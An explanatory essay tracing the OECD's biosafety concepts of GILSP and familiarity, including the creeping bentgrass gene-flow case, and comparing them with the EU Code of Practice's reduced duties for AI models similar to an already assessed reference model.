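# The OECD familiarity principle in biosafety and the review of incremental AI model updates

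## The 1986 OECD report and the rule for low-risk industrial organisms

Regulators of genetically modified organisms and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) both have to decide when experience with one thing justifies checking a similar thing less. In 1986 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income democracies, advised that manufacturers could grow a genetically modified microbe under minimal controls if the microbe was as safe as its well-known, low-risk parent. In 1993 it applied related reasoning to crops under the name "familiarity". Under some AI rules, notably the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, developers now have less to do when a new model closely resembles one that has already been assessed.

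Scientists make a recombinant DNA organism by joining DNA from different sources in the laboratory and inserting it into a host organism, which OECD texts also call the recipient or parental organism. The insert is the stretch of DNA that carries the wanted trait, for example the instructions for making one protein. A carrier molecule called a vector usually brings the insert into the host cell. In bacteria, the vector is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome.

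An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, using an automatic procedure that adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs improve. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A model update is a new version made by fine-tuning or otherwise changing an existing model. In both biosafety and AI, developers alter part of something with a track record, and someone has to decide how much of the earlier safety work still applies.

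### The Blue Book and the Council's recommendation

The early safety rules for recombinant DNA, which scientists set out in 1975 at a conference in Asilomar, California, dealt with research laboratories. A decade later, the technique was moving out of the laboratory, and authorities had already approved insulin and human growth hormone from modified bacteria, according to the Belgian biosafety service's *Biosafety worldwide* (biosafety.be). In 1983, the OECD's Committee for Scientific and Technological Policy set up a group of national experts to find scientific criteria for using the technique safely in industry, agriculture and the environment. According to Ilnicka-Olejniczak (1993), the group had about eighty people from research, industry, government and regulatory bodies, who worked for three years under the British chairman Roger Nourish. Their report, *Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations*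 (1986), soon became known as "the Blue Book".

The experts were not neutral about the new industry. Bergmans (2006), in *Basic framework for risk assessment for transgenic plants developed by the OECD*, a review written twenty years later, describes a "positive spirit" at the OECD, which expected considerable benefits from the technique and believed that scientific discussion would bring countries to a common view of its safety. The OECD also wanted fewer national barriers to trade. This outlook helps explain why the experts looked so hard for a class of organisms that needed little control, though it doesn't make their conclusions wrong.

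The OECD's governing Council took up the report's conclusions in its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Safety Considerations for Applications of Recombinant DNA*, adopted on 16 July 1986. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but member countries expect one another to do their utmost to follow them. The Council asked governments to share information on risk, examine whether their existing oversight was adequate, and avoid "undue burdens" on the technology. For industry, it recommended using organisms of intrinsically low risk wherever possible, and adding containment whenever a risk assessment showed that minimal controls would not be enough.

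In the preamble, the Council also stated that there was "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on the use of recombinant DNA organisms. The same document asked for evaluation and review and accepted that some countries might want a notification scheme, but the Council rejected the idea that the technique alone gave a scientific reason for a separate body of law. In 1990, however, European Union governments adopted directives specifically on genetically modified organisms, against what biosafety.be calls the general trend of the time. The disagreement suggests that a finding about hazards does not by itself determine what legal form oversight should take. In April 2023, two OECD working parties discussed a second draft of a revised Recommendation, according to the OECD progress note *Recommendation on the Safety of Recombinant-DNA Organisms*.

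### Why the assessment starts from the host

The Blue Book's central argument is based on how little of a recombinant DNA organism is new. The laboratory strain *Escherichia coli* K-12 has more than four thousand genes, so a K-12 bacterium with one added human gene is still almost entirely K-12. An assessor who knows the host well can therefore concentrate on the difference between the host and the modified organism. As Bergmans reconstructs the method, the assessor identifies the traits the donor DNA codes for, predicts how they will act in the host's physiology, and then tests the prediction. The similarity also helps with testing, because methods used to describe the host will generally work on the modified organism too.

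This works only if joining DNA from different sources does not itself create hazards that nobody could foresee from the parts. In the 1970s many scientists feared that it would. The Blue Book concluded that these hazards had remained conjectural, and it gave three lines of evidence. Researchers had run experiments to test whether hosts acquire unexpected dangerous properties from donor DNA, and had found no sign that they do. A more rigorous review of existing knowledge of immunology, pathogenicity and infectious disease had led national authorities to relax their containment requirements. And the recombinant DNA research of the preceding years had produced no observable novel hazard.

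These kinds of evidence are not equally strong. The dedicated experiments directly tested whether the feared harm would occur. The relaxation of containment reflects a change in expert judgement, which is only as good as the knowledge behind it. A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when much of the work took place under containment. But the record kept growing. *The OECD Blue Book on Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations* (Schiemann, 2006) quotes a 1992 talk in which the OECD's Bruna Teso cited more than fifteen years of safe laboratory and industrial work and about five hundred field experiments.

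### The criteria for minimal control

The experts turned this reasoning into a rule for factories called Good Industrial Large-Scale Practice (GILSP). A recombinant DNA organism that meets the GILSP criteria is as safe as the low-risk host it derives from, and a manufacturer may grow it on a large scale under the same minimal controls as the host. An internal OECD survey in 1988 found that several countries had adopted the concept in national guidelines but applied it unevenly and wanted the criteria explained in detail. The OECD's *Safety Considerations for Biotechnology* (1992) explained them, drawing in part on 25 real cases that member countries had submitted.

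The first criteria apply to the host, which must have an established identity and a well-understood taxonomy, and must not cause disease. It must also be free of adventitious agents, meaning stray viruses or other microbes in the culture. It also needs either an extended history of safe use or built-in biological limits that let it grow well in a factory vessel but survive poorly outside. Examples of such limits are an inability to make an essential nutrient or to form spores. The OECD listed *E. coli* K-12, baker's yeast (*Saccharomyces cerevisiae*), *Bacillus subtilis*, *Aspergillus oryzae* and Chinese hamster ovary cells as hosts already in use. It added that a whole species may qualify in some instances and only particular strains in others. Some strains of *E. coli* other than K-12, for example, cause serious illness.

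The main requirement for the vector and insert is that the assessor know what the genetic material on the vector does, where the inserted DNA comes from, what it does and where it sits on the vector. In many cases this means knowing the insert's full sequence. Neither may carry sequences known to be harmful, such as toxin genes. Both should be as small as their function allows, because extra DNA may add unnoticed functions. They should not make the construct more stable in the environment unless the intended function requires it, and they should not move easily into other microbes.

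Resistance genes receive particular attention because laboratories often add them as markers to pick out the cells that have taken up the new DNA. Such a gene must not pass to microbes that are not known to acquire it naturally. An assessor considers how often the gene might transfer, whether the transfer could weaken a medical treatment, and whether anything in the surroundings, such as antibiotics in livestock feed, could favour the microbes that received it.

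Finally, the assessor checks the finished organism, because two harmless parts might in principle be harmful in combination. The organism must be non-pathogenic and have no adverse consequences in the environment. It must also either be as safe as the host in the industrial setting or have limited survival outside it.

Suppose a company wants to produce human growth hormone in *E. coli* K-12. It puts the human gene on a small plasmid that lacks the genes for moving between cells and carries one marker, for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin. The plasmid is hypothetical, but the case follows a familiar industrial pattern.

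| Part | Criterion | The growth hormone case |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Non-pathogenic | K-12 is a well-identified strain that does not cause disease |
| Host | No adventitious agents | Tests find no unwanted bacterial viruses in the culture |
| Host | Extended safe use, or built-in limits on survival | K-12 has decades of documented safe use, so it needs no further built-in limit |
| Vector and insert | Well characterised, no known harmful sequences | The company knows the full sequence, and the insert codes only for the hormone |
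| Vector and insert | As small as possible, no added stability in the environment | The plasmid holds little beyond the gene, its control sequences and the marker, and gives no advantage outside the factory |
| Vector and insert | Poorly mobilisable | The plasmid lacks transfer genes |
| Vector and insert | No transfer of resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally | Transfer is unlikely, and the bacteria that might receive the marker already acquire ampicillin resistance in nature |
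| Finished organism | Non-pathogenic | The hormone has no known role in causing infection, and the host is harmless |
| Finished organism | As safe as the host in industry, or limited survival, with no adverse environmental consequences | The bacterium gains no ability to colonise new places, and ordinary hygiene limits workers' exposure to the hormone |

Suppose the company keeps the host, the plasmid and the marker, but replaces the hormone gene with a gene of similar length for a potent bacterial toxin. Every entry for the host stays the same, and the amount of new DNA hardly changes. The organism still fails, because the insert now contains a known harmful sequence and the finished bacterium is no longer as safe as its host. Failure would not ban the organism, but under the Council's Recommendation the company would have to add containment in proportion to the assessed risk.

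The Blue Book warned that a small genetic change can have a significant effect. Assessors can use a modified organism's similarity to its host to decide what to examine, but they still have to examine it. The Blue Book also called for a new evaluation when an organism moves to large-scale production. The organism may be identical, but a production tank holds far more cells than a laboratory flask, and an accident can release more of them. The OECD later treated laboratory experience as one of several factors in choosing practices for the factory.

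An organism could also qualify without meeting these criteria if it was built entirely from the DNA of a single host, or if it combined DNA from species that already exchange it by known natural processes. In both cases, it had to be non-pathogenic and have no adverse environmental consequences. Any other organism could receive the same treatment if an individual evaluation showed it to be low-risk. Under minimal control, manufacturers still had to test their equipment, train their staff and, as appropriate, check for live organisms outside the vessels. The OECD stated that zero risk was unrealistic even for GILSP organisms.

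Japan is a recent example of how far a government may come to trust such criteria. Its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) long kept a list of 350 combinations of host and vector and 636 inserts. A firm whose organism combined entries from the list could go ahead without the minister's confirmation, while other firms had to apply. METI's *遺伝子組換え微生物の産業二種使用等に係る生物多様性確保のための規制の見直しについて* (2025) proposes ending that step for GILSP organisms. It counts 235 GILSP confirmations over fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and reports that officials had never asked an applicant to change category after accepting an application. That is a good record, but it leaves out any firms that changed their plans before applying, and the applicants knew that an official would read their papers.

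Since 1 April 2026, firms under METI's jurisdiction, rather than its officials, have judged whether an organism meets the GILSP criteria, which remain in place. *大臣確認手続が不要な遺伝子組換え微生物の範囲の変更について（経産省所管分野）*, METI's summary of the change, explains that the old list was precise but hard to extend, while the criteria cover every organism that satisfies them but contain phrases open to interpretation, such as "pathogenicity" and a long history of safe use. The ministry therefore issued guidance on the wording. A firm's safety committee must make the judgement using published literature or similar information, and the firm must keep a written record of the result. METI can still inspect sites and demand reports.

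### Release into the environment

The Blue Book's experts were much more cautious about organisms intended for fields, soil or water. Bergmans summarises their analysis as a chain of five stages: someone creates the organism, it enters the environment, it multiplies and perhaps passes on its genes, it establishes itself, and it has some effect on people or ecosystems. The experts expected multiplication and establishment to be the hard parts to assess, because both depend on how the organism interacts with an existing ecosystem. A factory vessel largely keeps an organism from reaching those stages, but assessing a release into the open requires knowledge of the surroundings as well as the host and the insert.

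There was also no comparable experience to draw on. Forecasts were mainly extrapolated from species introduced outside their native range, new traits evolving in existing populations, and conventional agriculture. The Council therefore described risk assessment for environmental and agricultural uses as less developed than for industry, and judged general international guidelines "premature". It recommended an independent review of each proposal before release and, where appropriate, development in steps from the laboratory to the growth chamber and greenhouse, then to limited field tests and finally to large ones. At each step, developers would gather data to predict how the organism would behave with less confinement.

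Bergmans explains a weakness of stepwise testing. In 1992 the OECD published principles for designing small field trials so that they carried low or negligible risk, for instance by isolating the plants from wild relatives. If such a trial ends without harm, it may show only that the isolation worked. The many uneventful trials of modified crops therefore do not prove that the crops are safe without those precautions. A small trial helps with the next decision only if its designers use it to measure something relevant to a possible hazard, such as how far pollen travels.

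Bergmans observes that the Blue Book offers no real justification for the case-by-case principle. Teso, in the talk that Schiemann quotes, said the principle was adopted provisionally because environmental assessment was undeveloped in 1986. In a footnote, the Council defined case-by-case review as judging a proposal against the criteria relevant to it. This did not imply that an authority must review every case, since "various classes of proposals may be excluded". A government could therefore follow the Recommendation and still exempt whole groups of organisms from official review, though the footnote contains no test for deciding which groups.

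## What familiarity means and how it was used for crops

The 1986 Recommendation left open which classes of organisms governments could exempt from official review. In late 1988 a committee representing five US agencies, including the Department of Agriculture (USDA), asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for criteria to sort field tests of modified plants and microbes by risk. The Council's report, *Field Testing Genetically Modified Organisms* (1989), made "familiarity" the central criterion.

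Their task was limited to the environmental effects of field tests in the contiguous United States, and excluded human health and large-scale commercial planting. They held that an assessment should depend on the organism and the environment, not on the method of modification. On that view, a century of experience with conventionally bred plants is evidence about engineered plants with similar traits.

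### The 1989 procedure

An assessor using the framework works through three questions in order:

1. Are we familiar with the properties of the organism and of the environment it will enter?
2. Can we confine or control the organism effectively?
3. What would probably happen if the organism or its new trait lasted longer than intended, or spread?

The first question is enough to allow a plant into the field under established practice if the plant is essentially similar to known introductions and those have proved to carry negligible risk. If the assessor knows too little about the modification, the species or the environment, the decision depends on the other two questions. A sterile plant is easy to confine, provided that pieces of it are kept from taking root elsewhere, but an open-pollinated plant growing among wild relatives may have to stay in a quarantine greenhouse. Where confinement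 is uncertain, the answer to the third question determines how strict it must be. For microbes, the experts tied the second and third questions closely together, because microbes are harder to control and there had been fewer planned releases.

Lighter treatment therefore requires finding both that the new introduction resembles earlier ones and that the earlier ones did negligible harm, since a plant may closely resemble one that has caused trouble. The National Research Council warned that "familiar does not necessarily mean safe"; it means having enough information to judge whether an introduction is safe or risky. For example, some invasive weeds are kept out because botanists know them well enough to judge them risky.

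The experts did not always keep to this definition. They also predicted that entire classes of introductions might become "familiar enough to require minimal oversight", which suggests that familiarity alone can justify relaxing control. Under their definition it can't, because a class of plants that reliably became weeds would be just as familiar.

The experts had a long record of plant breeding to draw on for the second finding. In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the report's chapter on plants, they estimated that a single breeder of maize, soybean, wheat or potato might put 50,000 genetically different plants into the field each year. American breeders had made hundreds of millions of such introductions during the century without an unmanageable problem. The experts concluded that engineered crops with similar traits should pose no different risks, and that local bodies could oversee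 low-risk research, which made up "probably 95 percent or more" of the total. Plants with unfamiliar traits would stay under oversight until their behaviour was predictable and demonstrably harmless. The experts also found no documented case of a plant escaping from a confined experimental plot and causing problems in a natural ecosystem, but this finding covered only plots of one acre or less.

### The OECD's 1993 text

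The OECD took up the term in *Safety Considerations for Biotechnology: Scale-up of Crop Plants* (1993), which covers the stage when breeders move from small plots towards commercial fields. The similarly titled *Safety Considerations for Biotechnology* (1992) covers the earlier stage of small field trials, as well as industrial production.

According to the OECD's later summary, which reprints the 1993 list, familiarity with a new plant line includes knowledge and experience of:

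- the crop plant, including how it flowers and reproduces, what conditions it needs and how breeders have changed it before;
- the farmland and surroundings of the trial site;
- the trait;
- results from greenhouses and small field trials, with the same line or with others carrying the same trait;
- the scaling-up of conventionally bred varieties, and of other lines made by the same technique;
- related plants nearby that could cross with the crop;
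- interactions between the crop, the environment and the trait.

An assessor can use this knowledge to find possible hazards and decide whether ordinary farming practice will be enough to manage them. Bergmans stresses that assessors can also evaluate unfamiliar plants, and the OECD experts thought management practices might compensate for missing knowledge. The experts accepted that some effects are too rare to appear in small trials and that others emerge only after several years of commercial growing, but they still expected familiarity to help breeders predict and plan for many of these effects.

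Familiarity in one country may not carry over to another, because the assessor also has to know the environment. In its *Report of the Working Group on Harmonisation of Regulatory Oversight in Biotechnology* (2000), the OECD contrasted maize, which has no known wild relatives in Europe, with oilseed rape, which has several. In Mexico, maize grows near its wild relative teosinte. A Mexican assessor could have the same data on a maize line as a European one and still not know whether the line's genes would spread to teosinte.

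Facts about a crop's biology, or about how an inserted gene works, apply more readily from one country to another. OECD countries have compiled these facts since the 1990s in "consensus documents" on particular crops and traits. According to a review by USDA science adviser McCammon (2006), *The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development*, some countries let applicants refer to such a document instead of writing their own account of the plant's biology.

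### How familiarity differs from two neighbouring concepts

Familiarity describes what an assessor knows about a plant, a trait and a place. Unlike GILSP, which includes the conclusion that the modified microbe is as safe as its host, familiarity includes no conclusion about safety, and the assessment may still end in a refusal.

The OECD developed a third concept, substantial equivalence, for food. Under its *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology*, also from 1993, an assessor compares a new food with its traditional counterpart, for example by their levels of known toxins and important nutrients. If the two are substantially equivalent, authorities can treat the new food like the traditional one. If they are not, or if the comparison is hard to make, the assessor focuses on the differences.

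The OECD's example is a potato engineered to produce a protein from the coat of a potato virus. People have long eaten infected potatoes containing this protein, and nobody has linked it to poisoning. The new potato would count as substantially equivalent if the amounts of the protein were not grossly different from those in infected potatoes and the modification had no untoward effect on natural toxins or key nutrients. The experts said their report did not apply to environmental safety. The potato's history as food does not show whether its pollen could carry virus resistance to a wild plant.

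### One trait in two plants

Glyphosate, the active ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup, blocks an enzyme that plants need. Developers can make a crop tolerant by adding a bacterial gene for a version of the enzyme that glyphosate does not block. ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Opens GE Creeping Bentgrass Deregulation Petition for Public Comment* (2016) noted that USDA had already cleared soybean and several other crops with a similar protein when Scotts and Monsanto sought clearance for tolerant creeping bentgrass. The trait was thoroughly familiar by then, but creeping bentgrass, a turf grass used on golf courses, differs from soybean in almost everything else on the 1993 list.

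| What the assessor needs to know | Soybean in the United States | Creeping bentgrass in central Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Glyphosate tolerance | Glyphosate tolerance, through a similar protein |
| Reproduction | An annual that mostly pollinates itself | A perennial that crosses with other plants by wind-borne pollen, and spreads by tiny seeds and creeping stems |
| Life outside the field | Rarely persists without a farmer | Forms wild-growing populations |
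| Compatible plants nearby | No wild relatives | Wild-growing bentgrass and at least two other species, redtop and rabbitfoot grass |
| Interaction of trait and surroundings | Farmers can remove stray plants by other means | Tolerance is an advantage wherever people clear ditches and roadsides with glyphosate |

In 2002, while the grass was still regulated, growers planted 162 hectares (about 400 acres) of it for seed near Madras, Oregon. The fields lay inside a 4,500-hectare control area, where the state set isolation distances and other precautions. The planting was far larger than the plots of an acre or less on which the National Research Council had based its reassuring finding.

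The fields first flowered in the summer of 2003. According to Scientific American, researchers had placed more than 100 "sentinel" bentgrass plants at various distances to catch the pollen, and they also collected seed from "resident" plants already growing in the area. They grew the seeds in a greenhouse, sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate and checked the survivors for the added protein and gene. *Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass* (Watrud, Lee and colleagues, 2004) reported gene flow to 75 of 138 sentinel plants and 29 of 69 resident plants. Most of it occurred within 2 kilometres in the direction of the prevailing wind, but the furthest cases were 21 kilometres away among the sentinels and 14 among the residents.

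Those counts refer to plants that received the gene, and the share of seeds carrying it is much lower. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith (2017), in *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass and hybridization*, tested seed from non-resistant plants growing in and around the control area. In 2003, 58 of 15,963 seedlings (about 0.4 per cent) were resistant. They cite earlier findings that only 1 per cent of bentgrass pollen is still viable two hours after release. Even so, a wind of about 10 kilometres an hour carries pollen 21 kilometres in that time.

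Seed escaped as well as pollen when strong winds in 2003 blew cut seed heads off the fields. The growers removed the crop after that summer's harvest and Scotts began a programme to remove the escaped plants, but Zapiola and Mallory-Smith still found resistant seedlings from non-resistant mother plants in each of the next three years. They also found resistant hybrids with redtop, and one with rabbitfoot grass. The researchers did not sample the same area each year, so their figures don't measure how fast the gene was spreading or disappearing.

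Scotts agreed in a 2007 settlement with USDA to pay a $500,000 civil penalty for breaking "performance standards and permit conditions" and for the accidental release, according to the Nature Institute, which cites a department press release. A separate population from old seed fields in Idaho crossed the Snake River into eastern Oregon, where landowners found it in irrigation ditches in 2010. High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon* describes large mats of grass that trap sediment, slow the water and are hard to control. It also reports that the catastrophe some campaigners predicted did not happen.

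In January 2017 USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) stopped regulating the grass (*The Scotts Co. and Monsanto Co.; Determination of Nonregulated Status*, 2017). Under the regulation that Scotts and Monsanto cited in their petition, APHIS had to decide whether the grass posed a "plant pest" risk. A plant can block ditches without legally being a plant pest, so the decision does not show that the escape was harmless.

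The bentgrass case is evidence against assuming that a familiar trait makes the whole introduction familiar. It is weaker evidence against the 1993 concept. Scientists already knew that the grass was a perennial with wind-borne pollen and compatible relatives, and an assessor working through the OECD's list would have found each of those facts. But scientists had not measured how far the gene would travel from fields of that size.

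### Familiarity in US field-trial rules

In 1993 USDA put familiarity into practice with a new rule for regulated plants. Developers had previously needed a permit for each field trial. Under the new rule, those working with maize, cotton, potato, soybean, tobacco or tomato could instead notify the department, provided the inserted DNA met set criteria and the trial met performance standards meant to stop the plants from persisting. The department could still object. Developers could also petition USDA to stop regulating a plant altogether.

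In 1997 the department opened notification to nearly all plants that were not noxious weeds. American breeders and farmers knew the original six crops thoroughly, but the wider rule relied mainly on the criteria for the inserted DNA and on confinement. The reasoning behind the rule had shifted much of its emphasis from the first question in the 1989 framework to the second.

USDA replaced the system in 2020. The new rule ended notification and exempted certain small genetic changes that conventional breeding could also produce. It also exempted any plant with the same combination of species, trait and mechanism of action as one the department had already reviewed and cleared. This exemption applied familiarity more carefully than a rule based on traits alone, because clearing glyphosate-tolerant soybean could not have exempted glyphosate-tolerant bentgrass. In December 2024 a federal court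 in California struck down the rule, finding that the department had not adequately justified its exemptions. The ruling restored the older system of notifications, permits and petitions.

### The dispute over the field record

Critics of familiarity have mostly questioned the quality of the experience behind it. In 2002 another National Research Council committee, reviewing USDA's oversight of engineered plants, agreed with the 1989 experts that genetic engineering brings no new category of risk, but added that particular traits can still pose their own risks. It called for more outside scientific review and for ecological monitoring after commercial release. Without monitoring, a record of no observed harm is weak evidence of safety. Many trials could not have revealed harm even if researchers had looked for it. Zapiola and Mallory-Smith point out that researchers usually study gene flow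 in greenhouses or on plots too small to capture how far genes move, which adds to the weakness Bergmans found in confined trials.

Familiarity can also be applied too broadly. The OECD itself warned in 2000 that the concept would become harder to apply as developers worked with more organisms, traits and places. McCammon adds that the unmodified parents of newer products may not be as widely used and understood as the major crops. She also reports that a 2003 OECD workshop, held ten years after the OECD adopted the term, listed "familiarity" among those that still needed a clear international definition. Regulators could therefore use the term without agreeing on how much knowledge was enough.

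Defenders of familiarity reply by pointing to the thousands of field trials that, according to the OECD, had taken place worldwide by 2000, mostly of major crops such as maize, soybean and cotton. McCammon argued that regulators should streamline the assessment of products very similar to ones they had reviewed "for a decade or more with little or no concern", and use the time saved for new kinds of product. She conceded that the regulators' case was harder to argue because much of the evidence was unpublished, since journal editors rarely want studies that find no significant effect.

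The defenders have a strong case when the new product is another line of a widely grown crop, carrying a widely used trait, in the same region. Each repetition adds relevant experience, and a full review of the twentieth such line is unlikely to find much. Their argument is much weaker for bentgrass, because thousands of trials of maize and soybean provide little evidence about a perennial grass with wild relatives next to the field.

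The OECD's most recent restatement, *Consensus Document on Environmental Considerations for Risk/safety Assessment* (2023), leans towards the narrower reading. It pairs familiarity with a comparison between the modified plant and a comparator, usually an unmodified plant as closely related as possible. Countries have not agreed on which comparator to use, and some allow another modified plant. The document, also published as the chapter *Environmental considerations for risk/safety assessment for the release of transgenic plants*, bases familiarity on knowledge and experience of the unmodified plant, the trait and the receiving environment. That environment includes places where the plant "could reasonably be expected to grow", so it may extend beyond the farm.

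Familiarity then helps the assessor plan the investigation. The assessor decides what needs protection, such as honeybee survival, and sets out each step by which the plant could harm it. If the evidence shows that one necessary step is unlikely, harm by that route is unlikely too. If the evidence is inconclusive, the assessor can ask for new studies. The officials who decide on the release then deal with any remaining uncertainty.

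## Rules that ask less of AI models similar to assessed ones

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a developer can also skip some duties by showing that a new model adds no material risk over a suitable earlier one. This rule is analogous to the OECD's reasoning, but the Code's drafters did not cite the OECD's biosafety texts, and no author appears to have traced the rule to them. Even so, analogies can influence policy or law, and LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 for AI and examines cases in which the choice of analogy had such an influence.

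The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, covers only models "with systemic risk", the EU AI Act's category for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

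Before releasing a model, a signatory carries out a full assessment. It identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of a model.

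### The case for asking less

Evaluators' time is limited. When the Commission published the Code, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the AI Office had few staff, who "constantly have to meet urgent deadlines". They asked for an AI safety unit of 100 people. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) still reported criticism of the resources for enforcement.

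The drafters proposed hiring more staff, but a shortage of staff is also a reason to choose carefully what to examine. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a developer that trains a large model and two smaller, related models together. If the developer can show that the largest is safe, and gives the other two similar safeguards, most of the effort goes into assessing the largest. McCammon made much the same argument for familiar crops. This mainly saves work for developers and outside evaluators, because the AI Office still receives a report covering each model.

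An evaluator may also learn little from repeating a test on a nearly unchanged model. Under the Code's recitals, signatories "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate" to a model's risks. Anthropic likewise expects, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), to analyse similar models together "to avoid redundancy" and to justify each grouping. This argument depends on the earlier result still holding for the new model, and a shorter assessment might not reveal that it doesn't.

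Review can also delay an update that would make people safer. If a deliberate change materially undermines the case for a model's safety, the developer must finish a new full assessment before releasing the change. The drafters thought at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Bundling a fix for a newly found weakness with a large gain in capability could therefore delay the fix by about a month. A change that only strengthens a safeguard arguably doesn't undermine the safety case, so the developer could release it at once. This delay is a better reason to separate safety fixes from other changes than to review every update lightly.

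### The conditions for similarity

Like the National Research Council's 1989 test for field trials, the Code sets one group of conditions for the earlier case and another for the new case's resemblance to it. For each risk separately, the developer compares individual versions of models, so a fine-tuned version counts as distinct from its original.

An earlier model can serve as a safe reference model for a risk if:

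1. it was on the market before the Code appeared, or it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report;
2. the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards;
3. there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code presumes that developers know enough about their own models. For another company's model, the presumption applies only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.

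The new model is a similarly safe or safer model if:

1. the developer, having identified the risks, foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
2. the model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for general capabilities and for those specific to the risk;
3. the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

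A developer may disregard a small rise in scores that doesn't materially raise the risk. It must also apply "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The drafters gave no figure for this margin, but it should count against the new model. If benchmark scores can differ by six points by chance, two similar scores are weak evidence of similar ability, and the developer needs better evidence to claim similarity.

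A reference model may later lose its status, for instance because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The developer of a model that relied on it then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the skipped work. The dependent model can stay on the market with its exemptions during that time. A serious incident involving the reference model can call for earlier action, because the Code lists serious incidents involving similar models among its example grounds for updating a Model Report, and its definition of "similar model" includes reference models.

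The drafters recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. As of September 2026, the Commission's page for the Code mentioned no amendment. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting where signatories and the AI Office discussed how to implement the existing text.

### What developers may skip and what remains

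A developer whose model qualifies does not have to:

- have independent external evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment;
- give such evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards;
- publish a summary of the Model Report, or of its general safety framework if all its models qualify;
- send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, which developers must otherwise do for their most capable models. For this exemption, the model has to qualify on every identified risk.

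The developer keeps most of its own duties. It must still run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. After release, it must monitor the model and report serious incidents. In the Model Report, it must explain how each of the two models meets the conditions that apply to it and why no external evaluator took part.

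Campos describes the developer as having "very few specific things to do" on the smaller siblings. That overstates the formal exemptions, but it may be closer to what happens in practice, since developers can reuse earlier work and sometimes cover several models in one report. The exemptions mainly reduce scrutiny by outsiders, so a developer no longer has to involve the people most likely to notice if it has misjudged the similarity.

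### A hypothetical update

Suppose a developer has released model A after a full assessment that included external evaluators. The developer then prepares two updates. Version B is A fine-tuned to give shorter, clearer answers. Version C is B with added tools that let it run programs and reach other computers over the internet. The invented scores below concern cyberattack risk, and each varies by about half a point when the developer repeats the test.

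| Benchmark (per cent of tasks solved) | A, the reference | B, fine-tuned | C, B with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 71.0 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| Finding flaws in software | 38.0 | 38.2 | 49.0 |
| Attacking a simulated network | 12.0 | 11.6 | 31.0 |

Only one of B's scores is higher than A's, and the 0.2-point difference is well within the normal variation. The developer foresees no new way for attackers to use B, and the developer's checks show that B refuses dangerous requests as often as A. B therefore qualifies for this risk, and the developer repeats the exercise for the other risks. If B had refused fewer dangerous requests than A, it could have failed the third condition even with the same scores.

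C fails on its scores, but it would fail even if the developer had tested it without the tools and recorded the same figures as for B. A model that can reach other computers could carry out an attack itself instead of advising a person, which is a materially different way for the harm to occur.

The third condition is less clear about C. The drafters treated access to tools as an "affordance", something the model's setting allows it to do, and left affordances out of the differences that the condition lists. But a developer that knows about the new tools has reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased, so it would have to complete a new full assessment before releasing C, normally with external evaluators.

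### How the conditions compare with GILSP

| Point of comparison | GILSP | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A low-risk host organism | A safe reference model |
| Comparator's record | Extended safe use, or built-in limits on survival | On the market before the Code appeared, or a full assessment with an acceptable result |
| Knowledge of the comparator | Established identity and well-understood taxonomy | Enough knowledge of its design, behaviour and safeguards, presumed for a developer's own models |
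| Knowledge of the change | Well-characterised vector and insert, with no known harmful sequences | No known difference likely to raise the risk materially |
| Check on the finished product | Non-pathogenic, no adverse environmental consequences, and as safe as the host in industry or limited in survival outside | Benchmark scores no higher, and no materially different route to harm |
| Result | The same minimal controls as the host | Less outside scrutiny, with most internal duties intact |

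The Code and GILSP differ most in the record they require of the comparator. A model that went on sale the day before the Code was published can meet the Code's condition with almost no record and no assessment under the Code, whereas a GILSP host must have a long record of safe use or built-in limits on its survival. The model's developer must still know it well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable, but the developer will have few such reasons if few people have studied the model.

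The benchmark condition limits how far developers can exploit this. The drafters' examples of the most advanced models in July 2025 were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer can use one of them as the reference for a newer model only if the newer model is essentially no more capable. This rules out the strongest models released since, so the concession now mostly benefits developers of smaller and cheaper models.

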